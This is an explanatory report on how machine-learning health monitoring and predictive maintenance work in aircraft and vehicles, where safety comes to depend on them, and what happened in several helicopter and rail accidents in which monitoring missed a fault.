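# Machine-learning fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance in aircraft, spacecraft and vehicles: the risks of relying on it for safety

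## What do these systems do, and when does safety depend on them?

Health monitoring means collecting and analyzing sensor data to judge a machine's condition. Aircraft, spacecraft, trains and road vehicles carry sensors that record measurements such as temperature, pressure, vibration and electrical current, and engineers have used these recordings for decades to look for parts that are wearing out. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which software learns from past data what a healthy or failing part looks like instead of following rules written by an engineer. Manufacturers and operators use machine learning to find faults and to predict when a part will fail, so that maintenance teams can replace it first.

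Most errors in such a system waste time or money, but an error can kill people when somebody skips an inspection or releases an aircraft for flight because the software reported no fault.

### Ways to maintain a part

Engineers call leaving a part alone until it breaks "running to failure", and it suits parts whose loss hurts nobody. *An Analysis of Barriers Preventing the Widespread Adoption of Predictive and Prescriptive Maintenance* (Teubert, Pohya and Gorospe, 2023), a joint study by NASA and the German Aerospace Center, gives the coffee machine as an example. Running to failure is unacceptable for a ball bearing that carries a shaft in the gearbox driving a helicopter's rotor.

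The usual alternative is maintenance at a fixed interval, such as replacing a bearing after a set number of hours, whatever its condition. Engineers choose the interval by studying how long such parts last and deciding what risk of failure they can accept. In an example from Teubert and colleagues, accepting a 1% risk of failure means rebuilding a pump after 17 months, which is too early for the other 99% of pumps.

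Replacement at fixed intervals works much less well for bearings. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) describes a test in which thirty identical ball bearings ran until they failed. Their lives varied so widely that NASA concludes no time-based schedule would be effective. Replacing bearings early would discard some with most of their life left, while replacing them late would let others fail in service. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, whose 1978 study NASA quotes, had already found from airline records that for many aircraft items the likelihood of failure did not rise with age. NASA still considers fixed intervals sensible for parts that abrasion or corrosion steadily wears away.

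An operator can also decide when to replace the bearing based on its condition. In on-condition maintenance, a technician or a sensor checks the bearing, for instance for metal particles in the oil or a change in vibration, and the operator replaces it if the check shows damage beyond a limit. Predictive maintenance schedules the work from a forecast, which software makes by combining the bearing's present condition with a model of how damage grows and an estimate of future loads.

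The industry uses these labels loosely. Teubert and colleagues found that most of what companies called predictive maintenance in 2023 used rudimentary methods, such as following a trend in one measurement.

### From the first sign to a forecast

Suppose a small crack forms in the outer ring of a gearbox bearing, in the track where the balls run. Fault detection means noticing that something is wrong, because the vibration no longer resembles that of a healthy gearbox. Diagnosis means identifying the cause, here the bearing's outer ring, and often estimating how bad the damage is. Prognosis means estimating when the damage will become a failure, usually as the remaining useful life (RUL), the number of flights, hours or cycles that the part has left.

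In *Condition Based Maintenance (CBM) in the Digital Transformation Stream*, Airbus engineers Gros, Rolland and colleagues say that remaining useful life (RUL) should be given as a probability distribution, because future loads and the current extent of the damage are both uncertain. An estimate of 40 hours is of little use to a planner who cannot tell whether the true figure might be 10. Where no forecast is reliable enough, they fall back on early detection, which signals that a part has entered a degraded state but does not predict when it will fail.

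All of this has to fit inside the warning interval, the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure (engineers call it the P-F interval). In *Smart Use Of Technology To Reduce Maintenance Cost*, Sidhu describes a case from the airline easyJet, where he managed the technical side of the fleet. Data from the motor-driven actuator of an engine fuel valve first crossed the model's threshold on 14 September. The alert came on 22 September, after repeated crossings, and technicians replaced the valve on 10 October, before any fault had shown on the aircraft itself. Confirming the signal took eight days, and waiting for a convenient time to do the work took another 18. The valve lasted that long, but the same process would have been too slow for a fault that goes from first sign to failure in a week.

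### Two kinds of error

A monitor can fail to report a real fault (a missed fault, or false negative) or report one that is not there (a false alarm, or false positive). The FAA, the US aviation regulator, asks some operators to report both in its guidance *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022): faults that technicians confirmed and an approved monitor should have found, and detections that a workshop test did not confirm.

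The invented counts below are for a fleet of 1,000 gearboxes, ten of which have a damaged bearing.

| | Monitor reports a fault | Monitor reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged bearing | 8 | 2 (missed faults) | 10 |
| Healthy bearing | 12 (false alarms) | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the monitor reports, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of reports that are real faults, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless when faults are this rare, because the monitor in the table is correct for 986 gearboxes, while a monitor that never reported anything would be correct for 990.

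Raising recall usually lowers precision. If engineers lower the monitor's alert threshold, it catches more real faults but also sends more healthy parts to the workshop. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in October 2026 that maintenance firms are still adjusting that balance.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in service. It occurs, for example, when a model trained on flights in northern Europe is used on a fleet that flies through desert heat and dust. The model's recall and precision may then fall well below the figures from testing, with no outward sign.

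### Set limits and learned models

Older monitors compare a reading with a limit that an engineer set in advance. The FAA calls such a limit an alert level. In its example, a manufacturer might set the alert for a brake at 2% of wear remaining, and an airline might choose to remove the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair. Anyone can look up the limit, ask why it was chosen, and check that the monitor applied it.

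A learned model takes in many readings at once and uses past data to set the line between normal and abnormal. According to Sidhu, easyJet's newer equipment can collect up to 24,000 parameters, compared with about 390 before. Nobody could write a limit by hand for every combination of those. The main advantage of a learned model over a list of limits is that it can detect a pattern in which no single reading looks unusual. But engineers no longer have a simple rule to look up, and the model's behaviour depends on which faults the training data contained.

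In practice the two approaches mix. A learned model often produces a score, and someone still has to choose the score that raises an alert. easyJet's algorithms also draw on engineering design data and manufacturers' tolerances, according to Aviation Business News' *PAM Dublin 2025* (2025), which covers a talk by the airline's head of maintenance operations. Companies that advertise AI monitoring seldom say which parts learn from data.

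### How much rests on the output

The monitor in the table misses two damaged bearings. Whether that matters depends on how people use its output, and the possible uses form a four-step scale.

At the first step, technicians carry out every scheduled inspection as before and receive the monitor's reports as extra information. The two gearboxes with missed faults get the same inspection on the same day as they would have without a monitor, so the operator misses an early warning but keeps all the protection it had before.

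At the second step, a maintenance controller uses the output to change priorities. The controller moves aircraft with alerts to the front of the queue, orders the spare part and picks a night for the work, much as easyJet did with its valve. Other aircraft may wait longer, so a missed fault can stay hidden for somewhat longer than at the first step, but their maintenance is still due by the latest date that the approved programme allows.

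At the third step, the output replaces an inspection or postpones it past the old deadline. The two damaged gearboxes keep flying with no inspection due, and the operator relies on the absence of an alert as evidence that they are sound. Unless another check catches the damage, the first sign of it may be a gearbox failure.

The FAA lets an operator use a monitor without authorization for the operator's own tasks that have no influence on airworthiness. The operator needs authorization, known as maintenance credit, to adjust inspection intervals based on the monitor or to use it as the sole source for deciding that a system is safe to operate. The FAA's examples of that kind of decision look ordinary. In one, a technician accepts the monitor's data instead of opening up the aircraft and testing the component. In another, the data are used for the check that lets an aircraft depart with a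 listed item out of order.

The "CBM limit" proposed by Gros and colleagues falls between the second step and the third. It sets the latest point for an inspection, even if the monitor has reported nothing. This limits how long a missed fault can stay hidden, but it protects the aircraft only if the damage grows slowly enough to still be harmless at that inspection.

At the fourth step, the output triggers an automatic action. Software on a spacecraft might switch to a backup unit, or a car's controller might cut engine power. No person reviews the output first, often because there is no time. At this step, false alarms become dangerous as well as missed faults, because shutting down a healthy engine in flight removes thrust that the crew may need.

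### Where the models are in use in 2026

Commercial aviation uses health monitoring on a very large scale, with engines ahead of other systems. GE Aerospace's *Collaborative Insight*, a page on its monitoring service, reports that the company monitors more than 44,000 commercial engines, and its *AI in Action* describes the monitoring as AI-powered and continuous. Rolls-Royce's *EHM* reports coverage of over 8,000 aircraft, with AI among the tools. Teubert and colleagues attribute the lead in engines to how airlines pay for maintenance. Engine makers typically maintain their engines at a fixed price per flight hour, so they keep the savings from every repair they avoid.

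Aircraft manufacturers sell similar services for the rest of the aircraft. Airbus (2026) says almost 12,000 aircraft have been connected to its Skywise data platform since 2017, and in April 2026 it made Skywise the core of a new subsidiary. The US airline JetBlue signed up that month for its A320-family and A220 fleets (Airbus, 2026). Boeing introduced Dataliner, an AI maintenance platform built with Microsoft, on 20 October (Comoglio, 2026). easyJet, which has about 350 aircraft, had 22 predictive models in use and 60 more in calibration in late 2025, according to Aviation Business News.

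These totals overlap, because one aircraft can appear in both the airframe maker's count and the engine maker's. They are also a poor measure of reliance, because an aircraft can send data to Skywise after every flight and still go through every inspection in its programme. In 2023 Teubert and colleagues found that airlines still mostly repaired parts after failure or at fixed intervals, except for engines and a few other cases. None of the companies' figures since then includes the number of inspections that models have replaced.

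The benefits that companies advertise are mainly punctuality and cost. GE Aerospace monitors engines "to avoid disruptions" and claims to have avoided more than 2,000. easyJet credits its models with preventing 1,343 cancellations, 171 major delays and 662 minor ones between January 2019 and September 2025. Boeing advertises $1.2 million saved in a single month through predictive maintenance. Sidhu also lists a safety benefit: fewer unexpected technical problems at times of greater risk, such as the first wave of morning departures. On GE Aerospace's page, a manager at the airline Saudia calls the company's diagnostics team "our Safety net". That remark suggests that safety could come to depend more on such a service without any formal decision, if staff begin to count on what was introduced as extra information. GE Aerospace states that human experts make the final decisions.

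Some manufacturers openly aim for the third step. In *Future of Digital and AI*, Rolls-Royce promises analytics that minimise "unnecessary inspections". *Enabling the Journey Towards Condition Based Maintenance for Airframe* (Baris, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan by Airbus engineers for maintaining the aircraft's structure. Today's inspection schedules cautiously assume that airlines fly their aircraft hard, so an airline that flies gently inspects more often than its own use requires. The plan begins by adjusting the schedule to each aircraft's recorded use, then adds a fatigue model for each aircraft and sensors that look for damage, and ends with maintenance based on the structure's condition. Machine learning would handle volumes of data too large for conventional stress calculations.

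Companies' published success rates are a poor guide to whether such a step is safe. In 2019 Delta TechOps, the maintenance arm of Delta Air Lines, reported that over 95% of its predictions of pending failures were successful, which it checked by bench-testing parts for the predicted fault. This rate appears to measure precision, the share of predictions that were correct. If so, it leaves out faults the programme failed to predict, and could be the same whether the programme missed one fault in a hundred or half of them.

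## How does a model turn sensor readings into a diagnosis?

Nearly every monitoring system works through the same stages. A sensor records a signal, software cleans it and calculates a few informative quantities called features, and a model turns the features into a score. A score beyond a threshold raises an alert, and a maintenance controller decides how to respond. A real fault can be missed at any of these stages, including those that involve no machine learning.

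A gearbox bearing with a damaged outer ring illustrates the stages well, because engineers can calculate in advance how the damage should appear in the data.

### What a damaged bearing does to the vibration

The balls of a bearing run between an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which usually stands still. A cage keeps the balls evenly spaced. If the track of the outer ring has a pit in it, every ball that rolls over the pit produces a small knock. Because the balls roll between a moving surface and a still one, they travel round the bearing at a little under half the speed of the shaft. Multiplying that speed by the number of balls gives the number of knocks per second:

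fault frequency = (n/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

Here n is the number of balls, f is the shaft speed in turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball, D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and φ is the contact angle at which the balls press against the rings. If a bearing has nine balls, d/D = 0.2 and φ = 0, and its shaft makes 30 turns a second, the cage turns 15 × 0.8 = 12 times a second. Nine balls pass a pit in the outer ring on each turn of the cage, so the fault frequency is 9 × 12 = 108 Hz. For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the frequency is 162 Hz. An engineer can therefore tell from the frequency which ring is damaged, without any training data.

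The formula assumes that the balls roll without slipping. In *A Review of Rolling Element Bearing Vibration "Detection, Diagnosis and Prognosis"*, written for Australia's defence research organisation, Howard (1994) notes that there is almost always some slip, so engineers have to look near 108 Hz rather than exactly at it.

Finding the knocks in a recording is harder than calculating their frequency. The sensor is usually an accelerometer fixed to the outside of the casing, and the vibration weakens at every joint it crosses to get there. But each knock makes the surrounding metal vibrate briefly at its own, much higher frequency. In envelope analysis, software isolates this higher-frequency vibration and measures how its strength rises and falls. If the strength peaks about 108 times a second, the outer ring is the likely source.

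Howard graded machines from 1 to 10 by how hard it is to detect their bearing faults. Fans and electric motors scored 1 and helicopter transmissions 7. In a helicopter's main gearbox, the meshing gears add strong vibration to the recording at frequencies up to 20 kHz. Some bearings also move around inside the gearbox, so their distance from the sensor keeps changing. Howard expected none of the simple detection techniques to work there.

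Some faults hardly show in the vibration. According to Howard, a bearing whose cage is failing, or which has lost its lubrication, may seize with little or no warning in the vibration, and he hoped that temperature readings or metal particles in the oil would reveal the problem. The signal from a pit doesn't grow steadily either. The pit's edges wear down, which softens the knocks, and the separate knocks blur together as the damage spreads. The peak at 108 Hz can therefore shrink as the bearing gets worse.

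### From the recording to the alert

The choices made when cleaning sensor data affect what a model can find. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) cleaned sensor data from two types of Nokia device. They converted irregular readings to one per hour by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points, and discarded stretches with long gaps. They then clipped extreme values to the 1st and 99th percentiles and rescaled every channel to the same average and spread. They calculated all these settings from the training data alone, so that no information from the test period could leak into the model.

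Clipping extreme readings protects a model from faulty sensors, but it can also hide a real fault that first appears as a brief spike, because it reduces the spike to the level of an ordinary high reading. Hourly readings would also hide any change that lasts only minutes.

Software then calculates the features. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard ones for vibration. The root mean square measures the vibration's overall strength. Kurtosis measures how spiky the vibration is, so it is sensitive to knocks. The crest factor is the highest peak divided by the root mean square. It rises when a few sharp knocks appear but can fall again once the damage spreads and the whole recording gets louder. Zou and colleagues also use the envelope spectrum and supply the model with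 the bearing's calculated fault frequencies.

The model combines the features into a score, such as a probability of damage, and the system compares the score with a threshold. Many systems wait for repeated crossings before they alert anyone. easyJet's system, for example, waited eight days before alerting anyone about a fuel valve. Waiting filters out chance readings but leaves less time to act on the warning.

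A formula and a fixed limit may be enough for one bearing on a fan that turns at constant speed. On an aircraft, the readings change with speed, load and air temperature, which vary constantly. A learned model can take these conditions into account and pick up relationships between sensors. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated a light aircraft's piston engine in *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*. In the simulation, a crack in one of the baffles that guide cooling air made the first cylinder much hotter but hardly changed the oil's temperature and pressure. Hot weather or a hard climb should heat the other cylinders and the oil as well.

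Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are on the training data. The three designs below differ in their training data and loss, and those differences largely determine which faults each tends to miss.

### A classifier trained on labelled faults

A classifier chooses between named conditions. It is trained on recordings labelled "normal", "cylinder crack", "oil leak" and so on. Wei and colleagues generated their training data with a flight simulator for a Cessna 172P, a small propeller aircraft. They simulated 80 five-minute flights for each of 20 conditions (19 engine faults and normal running) and recorded 23 sensor channels.

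Every simulated flight had a twin that was identical, including the random sensor noise, but had no fault. Subtracting the twin's readings left a residual, the part of the readings caused by the fault. The classifier, a neural network, received both the raw readings and the residuals. It scanned 30 seconds of data for characteristic shapes and gave each of the 20 conditions a probability.

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If a recording shows a cylinder crack and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.61, so training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

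A classifier typically misses a fault that is not on its list. Its 20 probabilities always add up to one, and a twenty-first kind of fault has no output of its own, so the classifier has to divide all the probability among the existing labels. If the fault resembles normal running in most channels, much of the probability may go to "normal".

Rare faults cause trouble even when they are on the list. In a fleet with 990 healthy gearboxes and ten damaged ones, the average loss mostly reflects the healthy ones, so a model can have a low loss and still diagnose the damaged ones poorly. Engineers can give the rare examples more weight or create artificial ones. Özcan (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in aircraft engine maintenance using the C-MAPSS dataset*, created artificial examples for some of the 13 models he compared. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating equal numbers of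 every condition, so 95% of their flights had a fault. In a real fleet almost every flight is normal, so the same classifier's precision would be much lower.

Because no real aircraft has a perfect twin, Wei and colleagues built a second version in which another network, trained on healthy flights, predicts what the sensors should read. It performed only 0.6% worse, though still on simulated flights. Across 24 combinations, they found that the quality of the residuals mattered about five times as much as the choice of classifier.

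### An autoencoder trained on healthy data

An autoencoder is a network that learns without examples of faults. It compresses a stretch of sensor data into a small set of numbers, then rebuilds the original from them. Training on healthy data minimises the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. The compressed form can't hold every detail, so the network learns regularities in the healthy data. For instance, if oil pressure always falls as the oil warms and thins, one number can represent both pressure and temperature.

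In service, the reconstruction error serves as the score. Suppose the oil is warm but its pressure has not fallen as it normally would. Both readings may be within their limits, but the autoencoder reconstructs them as a pair typical of normal operation, so the error rises and triggers an alert if it crosses the threshold. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) applies this design to simulated jet engines. Its network carries information from one time step to the next, so it can learn how readings normally change over time as well as how they normally combine. The system is meant to raise an alert during the last 10% of an engine's life.

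An autoencoder misses a fault when it can rebuild the faulty readings well. This happens when the readings look much like some healthy state, or when the network is so flexible that it reproduces almost any input. Averaging the error across sensors can also hide a fault that affects only one of them. If one of 23 channels is wrong by three standard deviations, its squared error is 9, but that adds only about 0.4 to the average, which may be no more than the ordinary variation between flights.

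The training data are another source of risk, because someone has to confirm that they came from healthy engines. If several of the engines had an unnoticed defect, the autoencoder learns the defect as normal operation. The same can happen gradually when engineers keep retraining the model on recent data from an ageing fleet.

An alert from an autoencoder also does not name the fault. Technicians learn that the readings are unusual, and perhaps which channels the model reconstructed least accurately, but they have to diagnose the fault themselves. Healthy engines can also produce large reconstruction errors in unfamiliar conditions. On real airliner data in *Pneuma* (2026), a benchmark for aircraft maintenance, anomaly detectors did substantially worse than classifiers trained on labels.

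### A regression model for remaining useful life

A regression model outputs a number, in this case the remaining useful life. It is trained on histories that run to failure, so that each earlier reading can be labelled with the true remaining life. The most widely used histories are simulated. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues started each virtual jet engine with a random amount of wear. Its efficiency and air flow then declined at an accelerating rate until a health index reached zero. NASA released the simulated data for a competition in 2008.

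With real equipment, the labels come from maintenance records. El-Ghoussani and colleagues counted the days from each reading to the next logged repair and left out readings with no later repair, because nobody knows how long those devices would have lasted. On an aircraft, such a label would often be wrong because technicians usually replace a part before it fails. The model would then learn when technicians replace parts rather than how long the parts can last.

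Many teams also cap the remaining-life labels, because a nearly new engine shows few signs of how long it will last. Ramasso and Saxena report in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* that one prize-winning entry in NASA's competition treated every life above 130 cycles as 130. The overall winner estimated remaining life by condensing each engine's readings into a single health curve, looking for similar curves in a library of engines that had already failed, and combining those engines' remaining lives.

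The usual loss is the mean squared error, which treats early and late predictions alike. For safety they are very different. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, notes that underestimating an engine's life wastes money, while overestimating it can lead to a failure in flight. The competition's score therefore punishes late predictions more. With the error d equal to predicted minus true remaining life, each engine adds

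exp(d/10) − 1 if the prediction is late (d is zero or more)

exp(−d/13) − 1 if it is early (d is below zero)

and the lowest total wins.

| Size of error | Penalty if late | Penalty if early | Squared error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 1.72 | 1.16 | 100 |
| 20 cycles | 6.39 | 3.66 | 400 |
| 50 cycles | 147.4 | 45.8 | 2,500 |

The penalties grow so fast that one engine can account for most of the total. One prediction that is 50 cycles late adds as much to the total as 23 predictions that are each 20 cycles late. For this reason, *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) recommends also checking the ordinary error measures.

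The NASA score is still a poor measure of safety. Suppose that, given its sensor readings, an engine is equally likely to have 20 or 60 cycles left. Predicting 40 cycles minimizes the expected squared error, while predicting about 36 minimizes the expected NASA score. That is only slightly more cautious, and half of such engines would fail about 16 cycles earlier than predicted. To avoid this, an operator needs a prediction near the low end of the range, and so needs to know the range.

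A regression model typically misses a fault by overestimating the remaining life, and this error matters most near the end of that life. Özcan uses the forecast to predict whether the engine will fail within the next 30 cycles. If the true remaining life is 25 cycles and the model predicts 45, a maintenance planner who uses that limit gets no alert. The same 20-cycle error in an engine with 150 cycles left would not affect the alert, yet both errors count equally in the average. The forecast also assumes that future use will resemble past use, which stops being true when an airline moves the aircraft to harder routes.

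### Why labelled failures are scarce

Classifiers need labelled faults and regression models need histories that end in failure, and aviation produces few of either. Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Fusing physics-based and deep learning models for prognostics*, give three reasons: failures are rare, technicians maintain parts before they fail, and machines work in too many different conditions for a handful of failures to represent. Better preventive maintenance therefore leaves an operator with fewer failures to use as training data.

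Researchers cannot get much of the data that exists. Ramasso and Saxena write that machines in service often lack the right sensors and that their owners cannot share the data for commercial reasons. Özcan writes that researchers seldom get real engine data because of confidentiality agreements and safety protocols. Wei and colleagues note that collecting enough labelled examples of faults such as a cracked cylinder can take years.

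Researchers rely on simulators and test rigs for labelled examples of faults. On a rig, for instance, they can damage bearings on purpose. Both sources can provide as many examples as researchers want, but only of the kinds of fault that somebody thought to simulate or create.

### Adding physics to the model

Hybrid models use engineering knowledge to make up for some of the missing data. Arias Chao and colleagues began with a physics model of a jet engine, which calculates temperatures and pressures from altitude, speed, throttle setting and the condition of the turbines. Software adjusted three hidden quantities (the efficiency of the high-pressure turbine, and the efficiency and flow of the low-pressure turbine) until the calculated readings matched the measured ones. A neural network then received these estimates, along with calculated values for places in the engine that have no sensor,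 which raised its inputs from 20 to 50.

The method helps because a high temperature reading can come from a hard climb or a worn turbine. The physics model already accounts for the climb, so a drop in estimated efficiency points to wear. Arias Chao and colleagues trained the network on six simulated engines and tested it on three others, two of which flew shorter and lower flights than any engine in the training data. Combining the network with the physics model gave usable predictions earlier than networks alone, extending the prediction horizon by nearly 127%.

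The software still needed data from engines that had run to failure, though fewer of them. It also had only three quantities it could adjust to explain deterioration, all of them in the turbines. If the compressor were wearing out, the software might match the readings by lowering its estimate of the turbine's efficiency, which would point to the wrong part.

### Pretrained time-series models

Developers pretrain a large network on measurements from many sources, often by having it forecast the next readings. Engineers then adapt it to a particular machine, using far fewer examples than they would need to train a new model.

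El-Ghoussani and colleagues left Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, unchanged and trained only a small network to convert its internal description of the last few hours of data into an estimate of the device's remaining life. On the first type of Nokia device, the average error was 44 days, against 88 for the best model trained from scratch. The root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, improved much less, from 98 days to 81. This figure matters more for safety, because a slightly wrong forecast rarely causes a missed fault.

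A pretrained model can also work without further training. In *TSFM in-context learning for time-series classification of bearing health status*, a Siemens study, Tokic, Djukanović and colleagues (2025) gave a model labelled vibration examples from a press motor, followed by a new recording, all in its input. The model continued the pattern and returned a probability for each state of health. In *AeroGPT*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead used fine-tuning. They reasoned that vibration and sound are physically alike, so they took a model trained on sound and fine-tuned it to name aircraft-engine bearing faults in words.

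A simple model trained on data from the right machine can do at least as well as a pretrained one. In *Pneuma*'s test of forecasting aircraft sensor readings, the pretrained models were given only five examples each, and the best of them outperformed most of the models fully trained on the aircraft data. But none had a better overall score than DLinear, a very simple model that was fully trained on that data.

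Diagnosis is even harder on a machine the model was not trained on. Zou and colleagues pretrained their model on several public collections of bearing data and tested it on a machine that was not among them. It identified the bearing's condition correctly 20% of the time, and 96% of the time after they added five labelled samples of each condition from that machine. An airline may wait years to get five samples of a cracked bearing, although they are easy to obtain on a test rig.

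## What has happened when health monitoring missed a fault?

Five well-documented cases show how health monitoring can miss a fault. Four involve helicopters that carried workers to offshore platforms, and one involves a freight train in Ohio.

Investigators describe the monitors in all five cases as using set limits on vibration, metal in the oil or temperature. Two of the helicopters, an EC225 and an AW139, may be exceptions. The UK aviation regulator's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (CAA, 2012) reports that the makers of those types were already preparing to add learned anomaly detection. No investigator blames a learned model for a miss. The cases still matter for learned models, because they would have had to use the same sensors and report to the same maintenance staff.

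| Case | Outcome | What the monitors measured | How the warning failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Puma G-REDL, 2009 | Everyone on board died | Metal in the oil, vibration | Staff misidentified a metal particle; vibration looked normal |
| EC225 LN-OJF, 2016 | All 13 on board died | Metal in the oil, vibration | Hardly any sign reached the sensors |
| S-92 G-WNSR, 2016 | Heavy landing, no injuries | Vibration | Staff did not recognise readings over the limit |
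| AW139 G-CIMU, 2022 | Technicians found the damage on the ground | Vibration | No sensor covered the bearing |
| Train 32N, East Palestine, 2023 | 38 cars derailed | Bearing temperature | One reading was below the limit and the next came too late |

All four helicopters had a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which records gearbox and shaft vibration and data on how the crew flies the aircraft. Maintenance staff copy the recordings to a computer on the ground, where software compares condition indicators (features calculated from the vibration) with their limits. A reading beyond its limit is called an exceedance.

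### No signal in the sensors

Both fatal accidents began in a planet gear in the last stage of a Super Puma's main gearbox. Eight of these small gears roll around inside a fixed ring gear and turn the rotor. Each runs on its own bearing, and the inside of the gear serves as the bearing's outer ring. If a planet gear breaks, the pieces can jam the other gears and burst the casing, and the helicopter loses its main rotor.

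Health monitoring missed a fault in the helicopter G-REDL, which lost its rotor on 1 April 2009, about 50 minutes into a flight from an oil platform to Aberdeen. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one planet gear. According to the report, the crew's first indication of trouble was a loss of oil pressure, about 20 seconds before the rotor separated. Seven years later, a planet gear broke in LN-OJF, an EC225 (a later model of the same family), while it was taking oil workers to Bergen in Norway.

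The designers had expected a failing gear to give plenty of warning. A worn bearing normally sheds flakes of steel (spalling), and the oil carries them to magnetic plugs called chip detectors. On LN-OJF the crack started at a microscopic pit in the bearing's track and grew beneath the surface towards the gear teeth, releasing little metal. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) puts the area that flaked off before the final break-up at 28 mm². Maintenance rules called for removing the gearbox once the plugs had collected 50 mm² of flakes, or a single particle above a certain size.

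The plugs also caught very little of the debris the gears shed. In a test the manufacturer ran after the G-REDL accident, the detection system caught 12% of it. At that rate, a gear would have to lose more than 400 mm² of its surface before the plugs collected 50 mm² of debris. Technicians inspected LN-OJF's chip detectors six times in the 260 flight hours before the accident, most recently about 15 hours before it. They found nothing, so a lower limit would not have helped. Investigators later recovered several particles from the oil cooler, where no inspection would have found them.

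Neither helicopter's vibration data showed any sign of the crack. In the AAIB's full account, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, Jarvis and Sleight (2011) point to two difficulties that Howard also raised in 1994: the vibration weakens on its way to the sensor, and the bearing keeps moving. According to the HUMS maker's training notes, a useful signal is less likely if the sensor is more than one outer-ring diameter from the bearing. A review of every case of this damage on the helicopter type up to August 2010 found no change in vibration in any of them, and all had been detected from metal in the oil.

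After the accident, the AAIB commissioned GE Aviation to run a learned anomaly detector on G-REDL's HUMS data. The detector also found no anomaly that could relate to the failing gear, whose readings were well within the range of the healthy fleet. Of these five cases, this is the most direct test of whether machine learning would have caught the fault. The test was limited because the model received condition indicators rather than the raw vibration data. A different calculation on the raw data might have found something, but nobody has shown that it would.

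Better sensors seem more promising than better analysis for detecting gearbox damage. The Accident Investigation Board Norway describes work at Cranfield University in which sensors inside the gearbox detected damage better than sensors outside it, but the data were limited and the equipment was not fit for use in flight. A redesigned magnetic plug raised the share of debris caught from 12% to 50%. The board still considered it questionable to rely on finding a few square millimetres of metal to prevent a crash. It recommended that regulators require gearboxes in which no single internal failure is catastrophic.

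The AW139 case was simpler because no vibration sensor monitored the part that failed, a bearing in the tail rotor that connects the pilot's non-rotating controls to the spinning blades. In 2018, an almost identical bearing had seized on another model, the AW169, as the helicopter left a football stadium in Leicester. All five people on board died. On 13 June 2022, after the AW139, G-CIMU, had returned to Norwich from a day of flights to North Sea rigs, technicians noticed a hole worn through the cover over the bearing. The bearing fell apart as they removed it. The AAIB (2026) concluded that the pilots would probably have lost control of the tail rotor if the helicopter had kept flying.

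G-CIMU's HUMS had 17 vibration sensors and could monitor 60 components, but this bearing was not one of them. The system raised no relevant alert. Leonardo, the manufacturer, later reviewed the vibration data, found a stable trend and concluded that the nearest sensor could not detect this failure.

HUMS had recorded evidence of the fault in a different channel, the position of the pedals that control the tail rotor. During one of the last flights, the cockpit recorder picked up a pilot remarking that the pedals seemed strange and that one was further forward than the other. The AAIB took data from nearly 900 flights and calculated the average pedal position for each flight with enough steady flying at 145 to 150 knots. The average was roughly stable for months, then began to drift around 7 June, about 15 flight hours before technicians found the damage.

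A learned model could have caught this drift, but only if pedal position had been among its inputs. The AAIB needed only an average to find it. It also checked four healthy helicopters and found that each had its own stable pedal position, so a check would need a baseline for each helicopter rather than one limit for the whole fleet. One failure and four healthy aircraft are too few to show how often such a check would give false alarms.

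The AAIB recommended that Leonardo explore monitoring pedal position and introduce vibration monitoring for the bearing. Italy's accident investigators, whose technical advisers came from Leonardo and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), objected that the effort might outweigh the benefit. They pointed out that the AW139 fleet had flown about 4.7 million hours with no accident that might have involved this bearing.

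### A signal below the limit

On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated on the 23rd car of a Norfolk Southern freight train in Ohio. Railroads look for hot bearings with trackside detectors, which measure infrared radiation as each wheel passes. The train passed three of these detectors before it derailed in East Palestine. Trains magazine gives the detectors' positions, quoting the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The later temperatures come from the Press Herald (2023) and Good Morning America.

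| Detector | Distance from the previous detector | Bearing temperature above air temperature | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milepost 79.9 | | 38°F (21°C) | None |
| Milepost 69.01, Salem | 10.9 miles | 103°F (57°C) | Non-critical alert to an office analyst |
| Milepost 49.81, East Palestine | 19.2 miles | 253°F (141°C) | Critical alarm to the crew |

Accounts of the railroad's temperature limits differ. Progressive Railroading reports that the first alarm band for bearings began at 170°F above air temperature, while Good Morning America reports that company policy required a stop and inspection from 115°F. The reading at Salem was below both, and the analyst let the train continue. No federal rule set the limits. Railroads install the detectors voluntarily and choose their own alarm temperatures, according to Roll Call (2024). The NTSB has recommended federal standards for the detectors.

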